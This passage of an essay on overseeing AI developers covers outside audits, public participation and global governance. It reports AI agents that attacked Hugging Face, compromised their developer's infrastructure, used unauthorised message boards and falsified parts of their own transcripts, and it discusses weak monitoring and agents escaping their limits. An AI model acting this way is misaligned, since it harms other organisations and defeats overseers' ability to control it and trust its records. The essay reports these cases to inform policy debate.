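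The agreed questions also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into other companies' systems, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI chose the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry did not cover agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, or their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. It is good evidence about what the agents did to Hugging Face in those weeks, but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI had its agents under control.

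METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, or nearly $67,000 for each day on site. Few non-profit groups could have raised that much at short notice. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents.

These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also made up the other 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators never caught the model lying but couldn't rule it out. They also found that the attackers had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. A second team using a different company's model would have been a valuable check, like a back-check in Gujarat.

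The hope of being invited back may threaten assessors' independence more than the free credits do. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, which were unflattering to OpenAI. But even an unpaid assessor can feel the same pressure as Gujarat's auditors, who also wanted to be hired again.

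### Evidence the public can't see

METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report shows what confidential access can add. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

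A company can keep relying on good safeguards as its models become more capable, but limited ability is only a temporary protection because the models are improving quickly. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

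Readers still have to trust METR on this because they can't inspect the examples. Publishing everything could reveal details that help people or AI agents evade the monitoring. A regulator with its own right to see the evidence could confirm METR's judgement without making the evidence public. Gujarat's back-checks worked similarly, since members of the public didn't have to measure the chimneys themselves.

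### Should private companies do the regulating?

Governments that lack the skill to check AI developers could license others to do it. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license private regulators, and each company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better or cheaper ways of achieving the result, while the government would monitor their performance and could withdraw their licences.

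Private regulators could pay for scarce experts and revise their methods without waiting for a legislature, but companies might choose the most lenient regulator. In Gujarat, competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it, even though the regulator could take away an auditor's certificate. A regulatory market would need something like back-checks, so that officials learned about leniency before an accident. It would also need results that officials can measure. Accident rates work for cars, but a government can't wait for frontier AI to cause catastrophes before judging private regulators.

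### The first state laws

California's legislature passed SB 813 at the end of August 2026. Stan reports that the bill gives the Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to certify "independent verification organisations", which could test frontier models before release. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the agency will bring together working groups to write the standards, and that verifiers would check whether developers follow their safety protocols and the law. A companion measure, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits.

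Registration would let the state exclude auditors who file false reports. But if officials interpret "audit" broadly, a ban on unregistered audits could also affect academics and volunteers who test models without a contract. These testers often find problems that a hired auditor has no reason to look for.

The Transparency Coalition's summary of the two California measures mentions no duty for developers to hire a verifier. A voluntary scheme will mostly attract companies that expect to pass. The state could make certification more valuable, for instance by limiting public contracts to certified developers, but a company with something to hide might still choose not to apply.

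An Illinois law, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. New York's RAISE Act instead relies on a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and does not require a private audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors, so its lawmakers may consider a bill in early 2027.

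Mandatory audits reach companies that would never volunteer, but they don't make the auditor independent. Gujarat's audits were already mandatory before the experiment. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with the large accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving them. Illinois could reduce the risk of lax audits by having a public body assign the auditor and by rechecking a large share of the audits.

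### Who pays, and who lets the assessor in

A common fund to pay assessors would be fairly easy to arrange for AI. Each frontier developer could pay a yearly fee set by law, and a public body could use the money to hire assessors and buy computing time at the normal price. A developer that disliked a finding couldn't withhold the next payment. The developers have far more money than the assessors need, so the difficulty is political.

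Access is harder because it depends on the developer's daily cooperation. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies to verify that the companies were slowing the development of more capable models. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found.

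Chiodo calls Amodei's view of what outside assessment requires "extremely naive". Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mostly need access to people. The OpenAI inquiry supports part of this argument, since its investigators had more data than they could read and found the conversations with staff helpful.

Evaluators who work beside those staff every day and go for drinks with them may also become reluctant to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls Amodei's arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating evaluators regularly would help, as would barring them from taking a job with the developer for some years afterwards. Even so, an embedded evaluator would learn more about how a company makes decisions than an assessor could on most short visits.

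*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Amodei's offer is more generous than what OpenAI gave METR, but a company that grants access can also withdraw it, so an evaluator with no legal right to access still has to consider whether the company will renew it.

### Who may speak

OpenAI and METR agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the inquiry. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote only thirty extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company included more than a hundred. They had to paraphrase some of the others.

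Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially confidential, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right at the outset has already given up on safety. Edwards expects redactions to be a "political and commercial question", regardless of the rules.

Some redaction is necessary for security, so a better safeguard is to let the assessor say whether the missing material matters. Wijk and colleagues, for example, open their report by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Such a statement puts little burden on the developer, and readers have good reason to be suspicious of any assessment without one.

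Assessors also need employees who feel free to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

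The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Sharing information with an assessor may have been part of a researcher's job and still have broken a company rule, especially if the rule was unclear. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, its remaining staff may now be more careful in interviews. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

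California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. Those protections do not cover conversations with a private assessor. Legislators could add certified verifiers to the list of protected recipients. Until then, developers and assessors could agree in writing before each inquiry on what staff may disclose.

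### Government assessors have employers too

A public testing centre does not depend on a developer's money. In the United States, that centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. But its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office after being asked to, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November.

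The arrangement gives political officials a way to influence the centre without leaving much of a record, though it isn't evidence that anyone changed a test result. A White House that wanted a popular model released could press for a favourable report, and one in dispute with a developer could press for a harsh one. A formal reporting line would at least let Congress and the courts see who gave which instructions.

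Secrecy makes such pressure harder to detect. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to make the government release information about the framework the White House could use to review advanced models. If outsiders don't know the criteria, they can't tell whether officials applied them in the same way to every company.

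One reason to use both private and public assessors is that they have different weaknesses. A developer can pressure a private assessor by withholding access, and an administration can pressure a public one through its budget and appointments. The two are less likely to be biased in the same direction, unless the developer and the administration want the same result.

### Audits that change nothing

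In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The law covers only tools that play a large part in the hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A missing audit might therefore mean that an employer broke the law, didn't use such a tool, or decided that the law didn't apply.

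CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses the New York law as an example of a scope too narrow to change what employers do. For a scheme to be useful, according to CDT, assessors have to examine the most important causes of risk, even when others are easier to test, and consider the harms that affect people most. The scheme also has to protect the public more than it protects AI companies, which could otherwise use a certificate to deflect criticism or defend themselves in court.

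The OpenAI inquiry only partly meets the first condition, because its scope left out the company's safeguards and the origins of the agents' behaviour. SB 53 has a similar problem with the second condition, because it focuses on catastrophic risk. A verifier who checks only whether a developer has followed its catastrophe plan would have no reason to notice a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice.

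Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote CDT's analysis, previously worked on responsible AI at Meta. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports her view that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe. In Gujarat, the dirtiest factories cut their pollution when auditors began reporting truthfully, but they did so under a regulator that could close them down. This suggests that an AI assessor's report will have a similar effect only if developers face consequences for ignoring it.

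## What does public participation contribute, and does it change decisions?

An outside assessor can measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but how much of that risk to accept is a question of values. Supporters of public participation want ordinary people to help decide such questions, and give three reasons.

People who live with a technology often know things that experts miss. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that organises public input on AI, gives an example in *Democracy and AI*. It worked with Sri Lankan groups to test chatbots on practical questions about the country's 2025 local elections. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the testers supplied the local context, and a developer in California could easily have missed this.

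People may also have a right to a say, even if they contribute no new facts. For example, the developer of a popular chatbot decides which political questions the chatbot will answer for millions of users, none of whom elected the developer.

Finally, people may accept a decision more readily if they had a part in it. The OECD expects early engagement to build trust. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies, Field Reid and colleagues (2026) warn that AI policy will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless the people it affects help to shape it.

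Each reason for involving the public calls for a different kind of process. Twenty local election workers may be more useful than a random sample of a thousand people for finding out what chatbots get wrong about Sri Lankan elections. A right to a say means little unless participants have some power over the result. Acceptance depends mostly on people who did not take part, and an organisation that wants only acceptance may be tempted to hold a well-publicised event and then do what it had already planned.

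### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in urban renewal, wrote about this temptation in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). The ladder has eight rungs in three groups, shown here with invented examples about AI.

| Group | Rungs, from the lowest | What it might look like for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | A company picks a friendly advisory board and cites it as proof of public support |
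| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | A company surveys users about its chatbot's rules, then decides alone |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | A citizens' panel can veto a rule |

Arnstein thought that informing and consulting people were useful steps, but that they became tokenism when the process stopped there, because officials could still ignore what they heard.

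The highest level on the OECD's shorter scale is working with people as partners. Perset and colleagues give two examples, an OECD working party and the Global Partnership on AI, and both mostly bring together governments and experts. An organisation can therefore reach the top of this scale without giving ordinary people any power.

Higher rungs on the ladder of participation are not always better. Nobody elects a panel chosen by lot, so voters might reasonably object if it could overrule their parliament. Limiting the panel to advice, but requiring parliament to respond to it, may be a better compromise.

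### How a mini-public works

Many mini-publics descend from the Danish consensus conference. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament and encouraged debate, held the first one in 1987, on gene technology in industry and farming. The process usually has four steps:

1. Organisers invite a large number of people at random, then draw a group from those who accept, so that it matches the population in features such as age, sex and region. The Danish panels were small, with about fifteen people chosen for variety from volunteers.
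2. Members learn about the subject from briefing papers and experts. The Danes spent two weekends preparing and wrote their own questions for the experts.
3. Members deliberate, often in small groups with a facilitator who keeps the talkative ones from taking over.
4. Members agree or vote on recommendations and hand them to whoever commissioned the process. The Danish panels presented their reports in public, with politicians and journalists present.

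The 1987 panel opposed funding for work on genetically modified animals, and parliament left such work out of its new biotechnology research programme. The Board depended on one client, as the US Office of Technology Assessment had. In 2011 the government decided to stop funding the Board, and it became a non-profit foundation.

A poll is cheaper than a mini-public, but Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indicators of what people think of different proposals. Many respondents answer without ever having heard the arguments. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a group, let its members learn and discuss, and then repeat the survey.

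### Taiwan's deliberative poll on false information

On 23 March 2024, 447 people in Taiwan spent an afternoon online discussing how large platforms should use AI against false information. The Ministry of Digital Affairs had commissioned the event from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which ran it with Stanford University. Software sorted the participants into 44 groups, timed the speakers and encouraged quiet members to talk. Each group then chose two questions for a panel of experts.

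Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) counts 436 people who completed the surveys before and after. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* gives the results, including these:

| Statement | Agreed afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 55.6% | −27.5 |
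| The government should suspend AI systems that break information standards until someone has reviewed and corrected them | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| The government should impose large fines on platforms that misuse AI | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| AI has a positive effect on my daily life | 76.5% | +9.3 |
| AI has a negative effect on my daily life | 34.9% | +18.8 |

Participants also answered about 4.0 quiz questions correctly afterwards, up from 3.5. They seem to have learned a little and become more cautious about strict measures. The biggest change was on disclosure, perhaps because they heard that published algorithms are easier to evade. But the ministry reports no comparison group that took both surveys without deliberating, so it is hard to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing videos or of taking the same quiz twice.

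Other answers are hard to use because they conflict. After the discussion, 85.3% of participants agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for the integrity of information, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both statements, although only one body can have primary responsibility. A minister could therefore cite the poll in support of either self-regulation or a new law.

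The sample was also less representative of Taiwan than random selection might suggest. The organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, or fewer than one in a hundred. They balanced the group by sex, age and region but not by education. About 88% of participants had a college degree or higher, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with about 54% of Taiwan's workforce. The discussion about fake videos therefore included few people who rarely use computers.

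### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is a free online tool for much larger discussions. In *Polis*, the tool's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), explain that participants see other people's short statements one at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own but can't reply to anyone else's, which leaves little room for arguments to go off topic.

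The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, recording agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It then places people on a two-dimensional map, where those who voted alike are close together, and divides them into two to five groups. The method uses only the votes, not the wording of the statements, so it works in any language.

To find common ground, Polis estimates how likely the members of each group are to agree with a statement:

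P = (1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone votes and keep the first few votes from pushing it to an extreme. Polis then multiplies all the groups' estimates together to get the statement's score.

Suppose that 98 people who like Uber and 38 who oppose it vote on two statements:

| Statement | Uber's supporters | Uber's opponents | Overall agreement | Score |
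|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's drivers are safer than taxi drivers | 94 agree: 95/100 = 0.95 | 3 agree: 4/40 = 0.10 | 97 of 136 (71%) | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| Every driver should have liability insurance | 69 agree: 70/100 = 0.70 | 27 agree: 28/40 = 0.70 | 96 of 136 (71%) | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

In an ordinary vote, the statement about safer drivers would win by one vote. Polis scores the insurance statement about five times as high because both groups support it. Polis weights the groups equally, whatever their size, so the larger group can't give a statement a high score by outvoting the smaller one.

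But the score protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough to form a group of their own. If blind people make up 3% of each of two groups and all reject a statement that everyone else supports, that statement still scores about 0.94 (0.97 × 0.97).

### vTaiwan

The Uber example is based on a real discussion. Taiwanese volunteers had set up vTaiwan, a public consultation process for new laws, with the government's support. In 2015 it invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and others to discuss the company on Polis. Almost 2,000 people took part. The organisers removed unclear, irrelevant and repeated statements and excluded people who had cast fewer than seven votes, which left 1,238 people and 98 statements.

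The voters split into groups for and against Uber, but both groups wanted compulsory insurance and fair rules and thought taxis could improve. The following year the government created a new class of taxi that passengers could book through an app. But the dispute continued, and Uber suspended its service in Taiwan for about two months in 2017.

In 2018 MIT Technology Review reported that about 80% of vTaiwan's 26 discussions had led to government action. That is a high rate, but "action" can mean many things. Officials also had some influence over which issues went to vTaiwan, and they may have preferred those on which they already wanted to act.

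vTaiwan turned to AI in 2023, with a grant from OpenAI. In an exercise on which AI issues deserved attention, 307 of 389 statements won at least 70% agreement. When a group of young people discussed how AI should vary between regions and cultures, only 2 of 51 statements did. People can agree on what is important and still disagree about what to do, so a high level of consensus sometimes means only that the question was easy.

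### A constitution written by the public

Developers can also use public input to train a model directly. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues, a team from CIP and Anthropic, used Polis to let members of the public write a constitution.

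Researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, sex, income and region, who wrote 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that this kind of training couldn't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

They then kept the statements that scored 0.723 or higher. Polis had found two groups, so a statement with equal support in both needed about 85% agreement in each (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). Finally, they turned each statement into an instruction for the model. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response.

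The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and one by Anthropic. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than bad.

The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's list in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the first model explained the evidence, while the second refused to answer. The first model declined to answer questions of political opinion more often, probably because participants had asked for impartiality. People who tried both models noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

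The researchers kept everything else the same, so the constitutions very likely caused these differences. This is good evidence that public input can change how an AI system behaves. It is less clear whether the model does what the public asked, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure this. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle.

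The constitution also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, for example when an honest answer would be unkind. Public guidance may be most helpful in such cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also points out that the process involves a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose govern everyone.

### An AI mediator

Polis finds statements that people already agree on, but it can't write a compromise. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to write one, the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public debate. It builds on *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), an experiment in which a model learned to turn a group's written opinions into statements the group would approve.

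In a 2024 study published in the journal Science, members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. An AI system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one with broad support. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it. More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

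An advantage of 56% to 44% is modest, but if AI can mediate about as well as a trained person, organisers could run thousands of small groups at once. Nobody had to act on the statements, so the experiments can't show whether members would still agree on a decision that cost some of them money. A developer whose model wrote the compromise in a debate about regulating AI would also have a conflict of interest.

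### The newest dialogues and assemblies

In 2025 CIP ran six rounds of its Global Dialogues, with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. Participants widely supported transparency and ways to challenge automated decisions. Some 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but only 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

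CIP also turns public priorities into tests for models. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 107 criteria for judging political bias, with over 70% consensus across political groups. Tests are more useful to developers than survey results because they show which answers people object to.

Governments have started to hold assemblies on digital technology too. Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, reports that about 65 Brussels residents will meet in autumn 2026 to discuss how the region could make digital technology sustainable, fair and accessible. Their recommendations will go to the regional government.

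The United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, drew 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. These participants were not selected by lot. Davies and colleagues want to add a "citizens' track". The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a "docking point" that would connect local assemblies with global institutions. In September, the Citizens' Track on AI campaign was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for those assemblies.

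### Who had to respond, and what changed

| Process | Who had to respond | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on Uber, 2015 | Nobody, though officials supported the process | The government created a class of taxi for app bookings |
| vTaiwan on AI, 2023 | Nobody | No known change in policy |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Nobody | Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models |
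| Habermas Machine, 2024 | Nobody, as it was an experiment | Participants' opinions |
| Taiwan's deliberative poll, 2024 | Nobody, though a ministry commissioned it | AI companies met officials, and the ministry points to a new law |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Nobody | CIP says that Meta, Cohere and government AI institutes used the findings, for instance to plan tests |
| Brussels assembly, 2026 | The regional government receives the recommendations | Too early to tell |

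Taiwan's anti-fraud law would be the most important change if the poll had caused it. The Ministry of Digital Affairs says the law matches what the public wanted, since it makes platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements and requires advertisements to disclose deepfakes. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that a platform can be fined up to NT$25 million (about US$780,000) if it fails to remove a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of a government notice.

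But the Taipei Times reported on 22 March, the day before the poll, that the interior ministry was already drafting the law and planned to submit it in late April. The cabinet approved the package on 9 May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024), and the law took effect on 31 July. The poll can't have started the law, but it may have strengthened particular clauses, which someone could check by comparing drafts from before and after 23 March.

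The poll had a more direct result on 17 April, when the ministry discussed participants' concerns with large AI companies. The companies were positive about submitting their models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre, but this was not a commitment, and they had their own reasons to please a regulator.

The evidence that participants learn is therefore better than the evidence that participation changes policy. Surveys before and after an event can measure learning within a day. Measuring an event's influence on policy requires knowing what officials would have done otherwise, and officials often consult the public on matters where they already plan to act. Influence would be much easier to judge if officials published their intentions before an event and explained afterwards what they had changed. More outside evaluators would also help, because the developers of Polis wrote the account of its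 use in Taiwan, the ministry reported on its own poll, and CIP described the influence of its own dialogues.

Some cases outside AI show more clearly whether public participation changes decisions. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and in 2018 about 66% of voters supported ending it in a referendum. The Irish government had promised in advance to respond to each recommendation. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a citizens' climate convention's proposals "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. In 2021 the convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

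### Is it tokenism?

Most of the AI processes in the table are consultations by Arnstein's standard, and critics can fairly call them tokenism if developers use them for publicity. This criticism is less fair to early experiments, because nobody knew whether public input could shape a model until Huang and colleagues tried it. It becomes stronger each year that developers know how to use such input but still make every decision themselves.

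The organisers' choice of questions can limit what participants discuss. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, three of the four topics were about how platforms should use AI to deal with false information, and none was about whether they should use it for this at all. AI companies can submit questions to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, which gives them a reason to use the answers but also some control over the agenda. Polis gives participants more freedom because they write the statements, although moderators still decide which ones to remove.

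A standing panel could set its own agenda. Since 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent council of 24 citizens that chooses topics for citizens' assemblies. The regional parliament has to debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain why it rejects any of them. A similar arrangement for AI could require a regulator or frontier developer to answer each recommendation by a deadline, much as governments must answer safety recommendations after an air crash.

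A company required to respond to a panel could still disagree or send a polite, empty reply, but the reply would at least be public. If the panel still existed a year later, it could ask whether the company had kept its promises, which a group that disbands after one weekend cannot do.

### Can deliberation keep up?

Public deliberation can be slow, but preparing and passing a law usually takes longer. A European citizens' panel on democracy took three months to produce 23 recommendations in 2026, according to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026), and a developer may release a new model in that time. Taiwan's organisers needed only about ten weeks to get from their first meeting with expert advisers to the ministry's discussion with AI companies.

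Organisers can also ask about values instead of technical settings. Advice on how to configure a particular model soon goes out of date, but people will still care in five years whether a chatbot should tell parents what their teenager has confided to it. This only partly helps, because many opinions combine values with beliefs about facts. In Taiwan, support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27.5 points in an afternoon, and new facts about AI could change it again. A standing panel could return to such questions without recruiting a new group each time.

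Simulating the public with AI agents would be faster still, but the early evidence is discouraging. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, repeated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle with AI agents, each starting from a real participant's answer. The agents reached full consensus more often than the people did, by 34 or 44 percentage points depending on how the model ran. In a version of the puzzle without a memorisable answer, agents in the model's reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers. Political questions differ from logic puzzles, but a government that used simulated citizens to save time might report a consensus that does not exist among real people.

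### Whose public?

Anthropic's models have users all over the world, but the participants in Collective Constitutional AI were all American. They also needed some familiarity with generative AI, because people without that familiarity had struggled with the task in trials. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that other communities might choose different principles.

The Global Dialogues cover far more countries, but with few people in each. If CIP had divided 10,000 people equally between 70 countries and six rounds, each country would have had about 24 people per round. Even a random sample of 24 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The results may describe broad global patterns fairly well, but a government can't use them to learn what its own citizens want.

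Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes another design, in which partners hold local dialogues within a common framework and a global report combines the results. Local organisers can use their own languages and examples and press their own governments to act. But someone still has to decide how to combine answers that conflict.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang propose a global citizens' assembly independent of governments and AI companies. Tang was Taiwan's digital minister when the ministry held its 2024 poll. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating but stops cooperating if they expect others to defect. They argue that companies and governments would slow down together if independent evaluators could verify what each was doing and all sides trusted a common witness.

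DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, objects that no global authority can enforce a global assembly's recommendations, and it favours local and EU assemblies instead. The experts in the European Delphi survey had similar doubts about global governance. Landemore and Tang can reply that a stag hunt needs trust more than enforcement. This reply holds only if both Washington and Beijing prefer a shared slowdown to winning the race. If either government would rather win, a trusted assembly would not remove its reason to keep going, even if that government fully trusted the other to stop.

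## Can separate national and private overseers govern a technology used worldwide?

A company can train an AI model in California and sell access to it in Nairobi on the same day. If it publishes the model as a file, nobody can recall the copies. An AI agent that escapes its limits can reach computers in another country within minutes. Most of AI's overseers are either national agencies, whose inspectors can't cross a border uninvited, or private assessors, who need the developer's permission. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) argues that individual countries struggle to restrain AI but can't remain unaffected by it.

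Control over frontier AI is also very concentrated. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10% or so (reported in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

### One agency or many?

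Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in earlier treaties and organisations. They call governance centralised when a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. The degree of centralisation varies by field. The World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most of international trade, while environmental governance is split among hundreds of separate agreements.

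Separate bodies can work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying gases with hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty was adding to global warming, and governments took almost thirty years to agree to phase them down. A central body such as the WTO can have so much influence that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid measures that might conflict with its rules. A central body also saves money, because governments and campaigners can attend one set of meetings instead of a dozen.

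The most ambitious proposals call for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors count nuclear material, install cameras and seals, and report to a board that can refer a country to the UN Security Council. An AI agency could inspect large data centres. It would have few countries to visit, and it could assure each government that its rivals were keeping to a limit none would accept alone. The best argument for a single agency is that overlapping bodies without inspection powers can't provide that assurance.

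But the IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency on the same terms would have more power over countries with little frontier AI than over the United States and China. Its inspectors also couldn't count copies of a model the way IAEA inspectors count uranium.

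Central institutions take a long time to build. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade talks that began in 1986 eventually involved 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for three years, then waited eight more for it to take effect. Those eleven years are almost three times as long as ChatGPT has existed. Cihon and colleagues add that talks tend to take longer when a few countries have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments, both of which are true of AI.

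A central body may also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that the US president could join without Senate approval, and the United States later left anyway. With several smaller agreements, a government can refuse one and still join another. Overlapping bodies can also start work immediately and continue when a member leaves, and the rest of the system can keep working if one part fails. If a central body failed, it could discredit better proposals that came later.

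When several bodies oversee the same issue, governments and companies can choose the one that suits them, which is called forum shopping. Rich countries used it to move talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the objections of developing countries. Campaigners also used it when weapons talks moved slowly, helping to create a separate treaty banning landmines. The United States led most of the successful examples, so for AI the practice would probably favour the countries that are already strongest.

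Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of oversight bodies matters more than their number, and that a badly designed central agency could be worse than none. By their criteria, the best arrangement depends on the job. Separate bodies can test models and share warnings without waiting for a treaty. But if the United States and China ever agreed to limit the training of new models, they would need common inspectors or something very similar.

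### What exists now

None of the main international arrangements for AI can order a developer to do anything.

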